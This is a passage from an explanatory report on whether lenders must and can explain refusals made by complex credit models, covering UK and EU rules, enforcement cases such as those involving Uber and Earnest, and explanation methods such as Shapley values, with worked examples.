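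The Commission also proposed that firms could refuse or charge for access requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A firm might have applied this to someone like CK, who wants an explanation so that she can challenge a refusal and get a contract. The Council's May draft instead requires the firm to demonstrate that the requester had an abusive intention, such as getting money in return for withdrawing the request. This would be much safer for refused applicants, but the Parliament has yet to agree to it.

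## What do UK regulators expect of firms that cannot fully explain their models?

UK regulators rely on general duties, and no UK rule forbids a lender to use a model it cannot fully explain. Nor does any UK rule entitle every refused applicant to reasons, as Regulation B does in the United States. Under data protection law, a firm that uses a fully automated process to refuse someone must give that person information about the decision. In draft guidance, the ICO interprets this to include the factors that led to the decision. The FCA expects lenders to tell customers what they need to know to make good decisions. The PRA expects larger banks to examine complex models more closely.

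The ICO became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, with the same role and powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Its publications still use the old initials.

### When a firm may use a black-box model

The ICO's fullest advice on explanations is in the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, and published in May 2020. It describes six types of explanation:

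- rationale: why the system reached this result, in plain language
- responsibility: who built and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review
- data: what data the firm used in the decision, and how
- fairness: what the firm did to avoid bias
- safety and performance: how accurate, reliable and secure the system is
- impact: how the firm considered the system's effects on people

The firm decides which types of explanation to give first, depending on the setting and what is at stake. The car-loan applicant mainly needs the rationale, which is also the hardest type to give when the model is complex.

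The conditions for black-box models come in the ICO's *Part 2*, on explaining AI in practice. A firm should use such a model only if:

- it has thoroughly considered the model's risks and likely effects in advance
- its purpose and its resources allow it to design and run the model responsibly
- supplementary tools can explain the model to a standard that suits the field, is reasonably sufficient to reduce the risks, and gives people meaningful information about the rationale for any result

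These conditions are more permissive than the CFPB's 2022 position that a lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving accurate reasons. The ICO and the Turing Institute assume that supplementary tools will often work. They want the tools to represent the model reliably, but they require only that the explanation be good enough for the risks involved. A lender could meet that standard with an explanation that is sometimes wrong about which factor mattered most.

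The guidance also has less force than a rule, because it is not a statutory code and the ICO presents it as good practice. The ICO has had it under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025.

### What the Data (Use and Access) Act changed

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, including Article 22, which allowed automated decisions only in three cases. The 2025 Act replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that they took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The ICO describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

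A lender can now automate decisions on the basis of its legitimate interest in assessing applications quickly. It no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract or get the applicant's explicit consent. Tight limits remain on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

In return, Article 22C requires the firm to have safeguards that:

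- give the person information about the decisions it has taken about her
- let her make representations about them
- let her obtain human intervention
- let her contest them

The first safeguard matters most to a refused borrower, but Article 22C does not contain the words "reasons" or "explanation". A lender could argue that it complies by telling the applicant only that a computer refused her application on a certain date.

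The ICO rejects that reading in the draft guidance it published for consultation on 31 March 2026. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says the firm must give "decision-specific information about the actual outcome" and cannot just repeat the general description in its privacy notice. For a loan, a person might need to know what data the lender processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. Like the CJEU, the ICO reasons that people need this information to contest a decision.

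The firm must also provide this information without being asked. The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026) distinguishes this duty from two older ones, to describe the system's logic when collecting someone's data and to describe it again when she asks for a copy of that data. In this respect UK law now does more for a refused applicant than the GDPR does in the EU, where she generally has to ask for the information.

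### Must the firm understand its own model?

The ICO's draft comes closest to the CFPB's position where it says that a firm "must understand the underlying rules" behind its automated decisions, or the factors that influenced them, so that it can explain them. The ICO normally uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice it expects. So in the ICO's view, a lender that cannot find out which factors led its model to refuse an applicant breaks the law with each such refusal.

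The word "or" makes this easier to satisfy. A bank with a boosted-tree model need not trace a decision through hundreds of trees if it can establish that high credit utilisation and a missed payment led to the refusal. The ICO's chapter on safeguards says only that the firm should be able to verify the results, and sets no test for how accurate the bank's finding has to be.

Some of the advice seems to be written for simpler software. The ICO wants firms to use systems that can produce an audit trail of the "key decision points", and to understand why the system did not select any alternatives it evaluated. A lender could do this for a short decision tree, but a boosted-tree model has thousands of decision points, none of which is key, and a neural network has no decision points.

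As in the EU, a decision falls outside these rules only if the human involvement in it is more than token. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should also have the training to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". They should meet the ICO's criteria in every case, so spot checks are not enough. Loan officers could hardly meet that standard with a model that their bank calls too complex to explain, so the bank would probably owe the applicant an explanation.

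The same chapter lists automatic refusal of an online credit application as a decision with significant effects, and freezing a bank account over suspected fraud as one that can have them. US customers with frozen accounts have no comparable right to information under the FCRA or ECOA.

All of this is provisional. The ICO's list of guidance in development gave winter 2026 as the date for the final version, and on 13 November the ICO still called it forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). A statutory code on AI and automated decisions will follow, probably in 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, as will the ICO in enforcement, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Articles 22A to 22D already bind firms, and the maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

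In October 2026 the ICO's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that the autonomy of AI agents is "not an excuse for poor compliance", as Heaton reports in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (2026). In its November report on advertising, the ICO added that as automation increases, organisations need to show "appropriate" understanding of the systems they build, buy or use, a standard that a firm could meet while understanding a model only in part.

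### The FCA's Consumer Duty

The FCA has no rule on explaining AI. It relies mainly on the Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023 and requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The part of the Duty on consumer understanding requires firms to give customers the information they need and equip them to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. Where appropriate, firms must also test whether their communications do this.

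The Duty could apply to a refusal, because an applicant who does not know why a bank refused her cannot sensibly choose between disputing her credit file, paying down her cards and trying another lender. This is an inference from the Duty's general wording. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, most of them then on the FCA's staff, wrote in February 2025 that the regulator had no specific requirements or expectations that firms explain how AI determines creditworthiness. Individuals also cannot sue under the Duty, so its effect on refusal letters depends on what the FCA asks of lenders.

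The FCA has recently preferred to publish examples of good and poor practice. *AI in financial services* (2026), updated on 1 December, collects examples from the FCA's supervision and from schemes in which firms test AI with its support. They show lenders what the FCA likes and dislikes, but do not require lenders to give applicants reasons.

### The FCA's experiment on explanations

The same researchers tested whether explanations help people at all. In *Credit where credit is due* (2025), Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed each of them five invented credit applications, with the applicant's details and an algorithm's decision. Participants had to accept or challenge each decision, and earned money for correct answers. Two of the decisions were right. The other three were wrongful refusals:

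- The algorithm used incorrect data, which showed a debt collection account that the applicant did not have.
- It relied on one factor, a debt collection account, and ignored an income of £180,000 and low credit use.
- It failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the average for past applicants, but did not identify which items mattered. The second named only the factors the algorithm used, with their importance and direction. The third combined the first two but left out data the algorithm did not consider. The fourth added the exact rule the algorithm followed.

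| Share of participants who... | All the data | Factors used | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| judged correctly, across all five cases | 82% | −3 points | −4 | −7 |
| challenged the incorrect data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| challenged the reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| challenged the failure to consider relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

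The last three columns show differences from the first. People who learned more about the algorithm's reasoning felt more confident but were worse at noticing when that reasoning was bad. Belton and colleagues suspect that when people are told a rule, they check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule is sensible. They did not design the experiment to test this.

Participants who saw the exact rule did worst, which casts some doubt on the idea that a simple, fully visible model is best for applicants. The result also suggests that a list of all the information the lender held may help people notice what the model overlooked, even though it seems less informative than a list of reasons. Naming the factors slightly helped people catch incorrect data, which is the error a real applicant can most easily prove.

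Because every participant received some explanation, the experiment cannot show whether an explanation is better than none. The algorithm was a small decision tree, and the explanations of it were true. A lender with a boosted-tree model may give applicants a false account of which factors affected its decision, and the experiment did not measure how that affects them. The wrongful refusals were also unusually obvious, since few people with an income of £280,000 are refused ordinary credit.

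### The PRA's principles on model risk

The PRA is concerned with whether a bank's models could damage the bank. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks and building societies that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It does not apply to smaller banks or to lenders that take no deposits. SS1/23 sets out five principles, covering how a bank identifies and classifies its models, governs them, develops and uses them, validates them independently, and limits the damage when they go wrong.

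Under the first of these, a bank sorts its models into tiers by how much depends on them and how complex they are, and examines the higher tiers more thoroughly. The PRA suggests that banks judge complexity partly by how interpretable, explainable and transparent a model is, and whether its design or data could be biased. (Interpretability has a smaller role in the US guidance, SR 26-2.) A senior manager must take responsibility for the bank's overall approach, and buying a model from a vendor does not shift that responsibility.

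A bank can therefore keep a black-box credit model if it accepts closer validation. The extra work gives it a reason to prefer a simpler model when the black-box model is only slightly more accurate. But, as under the US guidance, the bank can satisfy its supervisor without explaining its decisions to any applicant.

### Parliament's criticism

On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial regulators for a "wait and see" approach to AI. The committee thought the regulators were doing too little to prevent harm to consumers or markets, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*. It asked the FCA to publish detailed guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on how far senior managers should be expected to understand the systems they oversee.

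In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote that she shared the committee's view of AI's broad and long-term implications but did not agree that the Bank, including the PRA, was taking a wait-and-see approach. The Treasury agreed with the MPs that safe adoption of AI offered significant opportunities, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

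The Bank can reasonably defend its position on models, because SS1/23 was in force well before the MPs reported and already counts poor explainability as a source of risk. The criticism is stronger on consumer issues, because the FCA's own researchers had confirmed that lenders faced no specific expectation to explain AI credit decisions. The FCA followed with a review of AI in retail finance in July, covered by Computer Weekly in *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026), and with examples of good and poor practice in October.

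The committee's question about senior managers bears most directly on black-box models. If the FCA expected a manager to understand how a credit model reaches its decisions, a lender could hardly use the excuse that nobody at the firm did. The lender could keep using the model if the manager only had to understand its risks and limits.

### One refused borrower

Suppose the car-loan applicant lives in Leeds, and a bank's boosted-tree model refuses her in December 2026 without any human involvement. She should first go to the bank, which already owes her information about the decision under Article 22C. The ICO reads this as including the factors that led to the decision. If the letter says only that she did not meet the bank's lending criteria, she can ask for the factors, request a copy of her data and have a person review the refusal. The bank has a month to respond, or up to three if the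 request is complex.

The Consumer Credit Act 1974 also requires lenders that refuse applicants because of a credit agency's data to tell them so and name the agency. Applicants can then check their files for mistakes. It is less certain that the agency would have to explain its score to them. UK courts may consider the CJEU's rulings against SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet but need not follow them, because the rulings came after the UK left the EU.

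If the bank does not answer properly, she can complain to the ICO, which can order the bank to comply. She can also go to court under data protection law. Complaining to the ICO may take persistence, as by June 2026 critics were accusing it of ignoring thousands of complaints and were threatening it with legal action, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026).

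The FCA does not resolve individual complaints, so a customer refused by a bank would take hers to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can decide whether the bank treated her fairly. The FCA might ask the bank whether it had tested its refusal letters on customers, and the PRA might ask how it had validated the model, but neither would pass the bank's answers on to her.

Her position is much weaker if a loan officer who understood the model reviewed her file and made the decision, because Article 22C would not apply. She could still get a copy of her data and rely on the Consumer Duty's general wording, but no specific UK rule would oblige the bank to tell her its principal reasons for refusing her. A US bank would have to give her those reasons whether a person or a model made the decision.

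## What has happened to firms that did not explain their decisions?

German regulators have fined two financial firms for failing to explain automated refusals, and a Dutch court has ordered two ride-hailing companies to give explanations they had withheld. The nearest equivalent in the United States is a state settlement in which inaccurate refusal notices were one of several allegations. None of these firms is known to have argued that its model was too complex to explain. They usually argued that the method was a trade secret or that a person had made the decision.

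| Case | What the firm did, or allegedly did | Legal ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Card, New York, March 2021 | Gave women lower credit limits than men, according to customers | Fair-lending law | No violation found |
| Uber, Amsterdam, April and October 2023 | Withheld the logic of automated decisions about drivers | GDPR, Article 15 | Order to explain, then €584,000 in penalties for disobeying it |
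| Ola, Amsterdam, April 2023 | Withheld how it scored drivers | GDPR, Article 15 | Order to explain |
| Deutsche Kreditbank, Berlin, May 2023 | Refused to give a customer comprehensible reasons | GDPR, Articles 5, 15 and 22 | €300,000 fine |
| Credit agency, Austria, May 2025 | Said too little about its scoring | GDPR, Article 15 | Court found a breach |
| Earnest, Massachusetts, July 2025 | Sent inaccurate or vague refusal notices, among other things | ECOA, Regulation B and state consumer law | $2.5 million for all allegations together |
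| KSV1870 and Unsere Wasserkraft, Austria, September 2025 | Scored and refused a customer automatically, without explanation | GDPR, including Article 22 | Reprimand and order to explain |
| Unnamed financial firm, Hamburg, September 2025 | Gave inadequate answers to refused card applicants | GDPR duties of information and access | €492,000 fine |

### Customers who got no usable reasons

In the Berlin case, a bank's software rejected a customer's application for a credit card. When the customer asked why, the bank refused to give comprehensible reasons, according to BlnBDI (2024), the city's data protection authority. Enforcement Tracker's *Deutsche Kreditbank*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines, names the bank and dates the fine to 31 May 2023. It lists breaches of the duty to process data transparently, the right to information about the logic involved, and the safeguards for automated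 decisions. Meike Kamp, the authority's head, said companies must justify such decisions and "those affected must be able to understand the automated decision", as quoted in IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*.

In Hamburg, a financial company's software rejected several credit card applicants with good credit. They too asked for reasons, and the company's answers fell short of what the law requires, according to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the Hamburg authority's review of its fines that year. The authority fined the company, but reduced the fine substantially because the company had put considerable effort into improving how it handles such requests. The company accepted the fine. Thomas Fuchs, the Hamburg commissioner, listed complex decision algorithms among the practices that are opaque to the people they affect, and said that anyone whose software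 makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons. This was a general warning, and he did not say that the company had failed to understand its own model.

Similar findings in Austria came without fines. The energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft automatically refused a contract to someone whom the credit agency KSV1870 had scored automatically, and the privacy group noyb complained on their behalf. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority held that calculating the score and passing it on was itself a prohibited automated decision, as reported in PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. The decision follows the CJEU's reasoning in the SCHUFA case. According to noyb, the authority also reprimanded both companies for lack of transparency and ordered them to explain their decisions comprehensibly.

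Four months earlier, Austria's Federal Administrative Court had found that another credit agency broke Article 15 by saying too little about its automated decision-making. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the complaint dated from December 2018, so the complainant waited almost six and a half years for that ruling.

SCHUFA changed its practice without being fined. In 2026 it introduced a new scoring model and a free online account where people can see their data and current score. PwC Legal describes these reforms as a response to concerns that had grown since the CJEU's rulings.

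### Earnest's refusal notices

Earnest makes and refinances student loans. Its settlement with the Massachusetts attorney general did concern the accuracy of refusal notices, but only in part. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the document that records the settlement, also alleges that:

- loan officers overrode the model's recommendations without a written policy on when to do so
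- until 2017 the refinancing model penalised applicants for the average default rate at their college, which hurt Black and Hispanic applicants more than white ones
- until 2023 Earnest automatically refused anyone without at least a green card
- Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), is mostly about the discrimination claims. The $2.5 million covers all the claims, and no part of it is assigned to the notices. Earnest denied all the allegations and said it settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation.

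The alleged faults in the notices came from two sources. When employees refused an applicant by hand, they had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The model used details of an applicant's education, such as her type of degree and her college's ranking, but various versions of the menu left some of these out. If the true reason was missing, the employee picked another, so an applicant whose college had lowered her score could receive a letter giving a different reason.

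The problem was an incomplete menu and had little to do with complexity. Earnest's first refinancing model was a scorecard, and people chose its variables and weights. The official sample forms include a warning to lenders against this mistake of choosing the nearest entry.

The other fault is closer to the problem of black-box models. At some point Earnest used a model to generate the reasons for its notices. When this model sometimes produced no specific reason, an employee had to work out why Earnest's underwriting model had refused the application "without insight as to why the model declined the application". It is unclear from the allegation how often this happened or what kind of model made the refusals. But this is the only one of the cases that clearly involves an alleged failure by a lender's own staff to know the reasons for a refusal when it sent the notice.

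The settlement, which binds no other lender, requires Earnest to adopt "methods to ensure the use of interpretable models for credit underwriting" and to be able to check the accuracy of every reason on every notice. The first requirement goes further than Regulation B and resembles the CFPB's withdrawn 2022 position. But the settlement does not define "interpretable". Earnest could argue that a boosted-tree model qualifies if suitable software explains its output, and the attorney general could answer that only a model whose structure can be read directly qualifies.

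### Uber and Ola

The Dutch cases are about work, but the drivers relied on the same GDPR right as a borrower who is refused a loan. A group of drivers in London wanted to know how the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used algorithms to match them with passengers, set fares and score them for likely fraud. Uber had also accused some drivers of fraud and dismissed them by deactivating their accounts. When drivers asked for more information, Uber sent only a general description of the personal data involved, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the rulings.

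Both companies argued that explaining the algorithms would expose trade secrets, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this on 4 April 2023. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that Dutch law allows a firm to refuse access only where that is necessary and proportionate, and withholding everything was neither. The companies could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of the information. They had to tell drivers which factors went into a decision and how much weight each had "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. A list of data was not enough, but the court did not demand the full formula.

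Uber also said that its staff had reviewed the dismissals. The court found that these reviews were "only a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The court rejected one driver's request, however, and held that Article 15 requires an explanation only of fully automated decisions. Metikoš thinks the wording allows a broader reading and points out that the Austrian authority had adopted one in 2020. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a company whose staff genuinely review its algorithm's recommendations does not have to explain the algorithm's logic.

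Uber then failed to carry out the order for two dismissed drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. It gave them more information about the human review that the court had already dismissed as symbolic, and argued again that the decisions were not automated, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by ADCU, the drivers' union, which supported the case. On 5 October 2023 the district court ruled that Uber owed €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. The judge wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" because it did not want to reveal its business model. She accepted Uber's explanation to a third driver as sufficient, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023).

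This was the largest sum in the table for a failure to explain and nothing else. It came to €292,000 per driver, close to the Berlin bank's fine over a single customer, but it was owed to the drivers. The court could set such a penalty because Uber was by then under a specific order with a deadline, and Uber could have avoided paying by answering in time.

A larger case is now pending at the Amsterdam District Court. Richardson (2026) reported in September, in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, that WIE International, a foundation that acts for drivers, has brought a collective action against Uber on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. In its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation calls Uber's system for setting pay and allocating rides opaque. It argues that the system makes unlawful automated decisions and that Uber does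 not tell drivers how their data affects their income. Economists hired by the foundation estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. For the UK, the figures are 66.7% and £5,337. These are one party's preliminary estimates. If the court accepts the claim, opacity could become much more expensive, because Uber would have to pay for lost income across a whole workforce.

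### The Apple Card inquiry

Goldman Sachs decided who could have the Apple Card and set their credit limits. In 2019 one customer, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson, wrote that it had offered him 20 times his wife's limit, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. He accused the companies of "delegating credit assessment to a black box", according to Banking Dive.

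New York's Department of Financial Services examined underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or in effect, according to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021). Men and women with similar credit records generally got similar results. Linda Lacewell, who ran the department, suggested that some of the confusion arose because people who are only authorised users of a spouse's accounts may wrongly assume they have the same credit profile as their spouse.

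The department also called the bank's decisions "explainable", but it criticised the companies' customer service and a perceived lack of transparency, which it thought had undermined trust. The companies had meanwhile changed a rule that made new cardholders wait six months before appealing their terms.

The inquiry shows that a decision can seem inexplicable to customers even when the bank can explain it. But the inquiry mainly tested for discrimination. The bank's ability to explain decisions to investigators does not establish that each refusal letter gave the right reasons. Customers with surprisingly low limits may not have been entitled to a letter, because Regulation B does not require a notice to someone who accepts less credit than she asked for.

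### What the firms said in their defence

Uber and Ola cited trade secrets as a reason not to explain their decisions, as did SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria in the cases that reached the CJEU. Uber also gave drivers boilerplate explanations and denied that its decisions were automated. The complaint about Earnest's drop-down menu is in effect also about boilerplate. Earnest denied the allegations against it. Goldman Sachs was able to explain its decisions. The Hamburg firm accepted its fine, and no defence by the Berlin bank is on public record.

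The available evidence suggests that firms rarely defend themselves by claiming their models are too complex to explain. But the cases are few, and firms that settle or accept a fine leave little record of what they argued in private.

Firms also have good reasons not to argue that a model is too complex to explain, even when it is true. A lender that says it cannot tell why its model refused someone has admitted that it cannot vouch for the reasons in its notices. Claiming a trade secret is safer, since European courts must at least weigh that claim against the applicant's rights. Showing that a person made the decision is better still, because it can take the case outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. In a survey, half of UK financial firms told the authorities that they only partly understood their AI, which suggests that firms lack this understanding much more often than they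 admit in court.

It also seems that no US federal case has depended on a model being too complex to explain. In *Fischl* and *Treadway* people had assessed the applicants, CompuCredit knew which purchases it penalised, and the FTC's case against Rite Aid was about untested software. But these are only the prominent cases. A search of federal court filings, including suits that settled early, could find a lender that argued its model was too complex.

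### Why there are so few cases

Refused applicants rarely find out that the reason they were given is false, so cases tend to concern missing or vague reasons. The customers in Berlin and Hamburg knew they had not received proper reasons. An Earnest applicant whose letter gave a plausible but false reason had no cause to suspect it, and the attorney general found the problem by investigating the company's underwriting.

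Bank supervisors can find that a lender gave applicants inaccurate reasons, but their examination findings are generally confidential. If an examiner tells a lender to fix its explanation software and the lender does so, no case appears on any public list. The CFPB has sometimes published summaries of its examinations without naming the lenders. An applicant can learn from these that a problem exists, but not whether her own lender had it.

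The sums involved give few people an incentive to pursue a case. For breaches of people's rights, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Hamburg's fine was less than 2.5% of €20 million. A lender with annual revenue of €1 billion would take in the amount of the fine in a little over four hours. The German fines were still high by the standards of GDPR enforcement. Enforcement Tracker ranks Hamburg's 253rd out of 3,059, and Berlin's is also in the top tenth.

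Regulators with limited staff can recover far more money in other kinds of cases. In September 2026, 40 US attorneys general announced a $694 million settlement with the car lender Credit Acceptance over loans it allegedly knew were likely to default (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Joins Nationwide Bipartisan Settlement with Subprime Auto Lender*, 2026). A court still has to approve it. The losses of borrowers who default on such loans can be added up. The harm from giving an applicant a false reason for a refusal is much harder to value, because she might have been refused anyway, and what she lost was the chance to correct her file or improve her credit.

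### Could the firms simply be complying?

Few cases could also mean few violations. US lenders have had decades of practice in giving reasons, and most retail lending still relies on easily explained scorecards. Supervisors may also correct mistakes before they spread. The Apple Card inquiry, which had unusually full access to a lender's data, found that the bank could explain its decisions.

This reading is plausible for ordinary scorecard lending, though Earnest allegedly sent wrong reasons even with a scorecard. It is less plausible for boosted trees and neural networks, because an authority tested a lender's decisions on a large scale in only one of these cases, the Apple Card inquiry, and was testing for something else.

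The number of complaints about a lender is not a reliable measure of how many inaccurate notices it sends. Suppose two lenders each refuse 100,000 people a year. The first sends 500 inaccurate notices, and one recipient in a hundred spots the error and complains. The second sends 5,000, but the reasons it gives are more plausible, so only one recipient in a thousand complains. The regulator receives five complaints about each lender, although the second sent ten times as many inaccurate notices.

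A regulator could test whether the shortage of cases reflects compliance or undetected violations by drawing a random sample of refusals from many lenders, rerunning each lender's model with the stated factors changed, and comparing the results with the notices. If lenders with complex models made about as few mistakes as lenders with scorecards, compliance would explain most of the shortage. A much higher error rate would mean that violations were going undetected. Supervisors could also help by publishing how many lenders' notices they had tested this way and how many had failed.

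Some of the necessary records already exist. Earnest must keep the inputs and the model's prediction for every application, and report to the attorney general on its compliance for several years. Other lenders that can rerun their models on old applications could supply the same material. Marking the notices right or wrong would be harder, because the inspectors would first need an agreed way to identify the main reason when several factors overlap.

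## Can accurate reasons be drawn from a complex credit model?

A lender can usually find factors that counted against an applicant, even in a boosted-tree model or a neural network, but identifying the principal reasons is harder. When factors interact, sound methods can rank different ones first, and Regulation B does not specify which method to use. Some explanation tools also do little better than picking factors at random.

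### The methods in Regulation B's commentary

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two ways to select reasons from a credit score. For each factor, the lender compares the applicant's points with the average among applicants who just passed, or with the average among all applicants. It then names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. A lender may use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either.

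These two methods can disagree even on a scorecard. Take the car-loan applicant's, and suppose the averages are as follows:

| Contribution to log odds of default | Utilisation | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Average of people who just passed | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Average of all applicants | +0.1 | +0.2 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is 0.3 worse on utilisation and 0.6 worse on missed payments, so the missed payment comes first. Compared with all applicants, she is 0.8 worse on utilisation and 0.5 worse on missed payments, so utilisation comes first. Either order complies, and the choice makes little difference here because the notice would list both factors. But if a dozen factors counted against her and the notice had room for four, one method could leave out a factor that the other would include.

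Both methods also require separate points for each factor. A boosted-tree model doesn't produce these, so the lender first has to divide its score among the factors.

### Shapley values

The most common way to draw reasons from a complex credit model comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among players who contributed jointly. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, adapted his method to loan refusals at the US bank Wells Fargo.

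The lender chooses a reference record that its model would approve. Starting from that record, it swaps in the applicant's values one factor at a time and notes how much the score changes at each step. The changes depend on the order of the swaps, so the lender averages them over every possible order. For a factor k among n factors, the Shapley value is:

φ(k) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

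The sum runs over every set S of factors that does not include k, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when k is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before k.

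The Shapley values always add up to the full difference in score between the two records. On a scorecard, each value is just the difference in points for one feature, so the formula is unnecessary. Nair and colleagues point out that explanation stops being straightforward once a model contains even one simple interaction.

The calculation quickly becomes too large to do exactly as factors are added. With six groups of factors, a lender needs 64 runs of the model for each reference record, but with 30 separate factors it needs more than a billion. Lenders therefore group related inputs or use approximations. For factors that are not in S, the Wells Fargo version takes values from one reference record, while SHAP, the best-known software package, averages over values from other people's records. Two lenders that both say they use Shapley values can therefore be calculating different things.

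Another popular tool, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs for records close to the applicant's, and uses each factor's coefficient as a measure of its importance. Nair and colleagues argue that this fails if the refused applicant is far from the approved record, because a linear approximation may hold only over short distances.

### Counterfactuals

For a counterfactual explanation, the lender searches for the smallest change to the applicant's record that would have reversed the decision and tells her what it is, rather than dividing the score among the inputs. The CJEU suggested this kind of explanation in the Austrian phone contract case.

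The lender has to decide which changes count as small, and it isn't obvious whether cutting utilisation by twenty percentage points is a smaller change than adding a year of credit history. The search should also exclude impossible changes, such as having fewer past defaults next month. Nair and colleagues add that the line between approval and refusal is estimated from data, so an applicant who makes exactly the suggested change could fall just short under a slightly different estimate.

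A counterfactual may also omit the factor that counted most against the applicant. That factor could be her short credit history, but if paying down her cards would be enough to get her approved, the search may return only that change. This is useful advice, but Regulation B requires the principal reasons for the refusal, which may be different.

### One refusal with three answers

A small example shows how far these methods can diverge. Suppose a lender requires a score of 600 and calculates it like this:

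Score = 700 − 60H − 20U − 20Q − 80UQ

H is 1 if the applicant has a short credit history, U is 1 if her card use is high, and Q is 1 if she has many recent credit enquiries. Each is 0 otherwise. The last term takes off another 80 points only if she has both high card use and many enquiries. An applicant with all three problems scores 520, and the lender refuses her.

| Points attributed to each factor | Short history | High card use | Many enquiries |
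|---|---|---|---|
| Add the factor alone to a clean record | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Shapley value against a clean record | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Remove the factor from the applicant's record | 60 | 100 | 100 |

A clean record scores 700. Adding a short credit history lowers the score by 60 points, while adding either of the other factors lowers it by 20, so short credit history ranks first among the reasons.

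The three Shapley values are tied at 60 points each. High card use lowers the score by 20 points if it is added before the enquiries and by 100 if it is added after them. Each happens in half of the possible orders, so the average is 60. The enquiries average 60 for the same reason. The three values add up to 180, the gap between 700 and 520.

When the lender instead removes factors one at a time from the applicant's actual record, card use and enquiries have the largest effect. Removing either one alone would raise her score to 620, and she would get the loan. Removing the short history would give her a score of 580, and she would still be refused. A counterfactual search would return lower card use or fewer enquiries, but not a change to her credit history.

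If the formula had no interaction term, all three methods would give 60, 20 and 20. (This applicant would then score exactly 600 and pass, but the methods would also agree about anyone the lender did refuse.)

All three methods are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures how damaging a factor is by itself, the second gives each factor a share of the total, and the third measures what would have happened without that factor. When factors interact, "the principal reason" depends on which of these the lender chooses to measure. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, note that neither the statutes nor Regulation B defines the term well. They warn that turning it into a formula could suggest a precision the law does not have.

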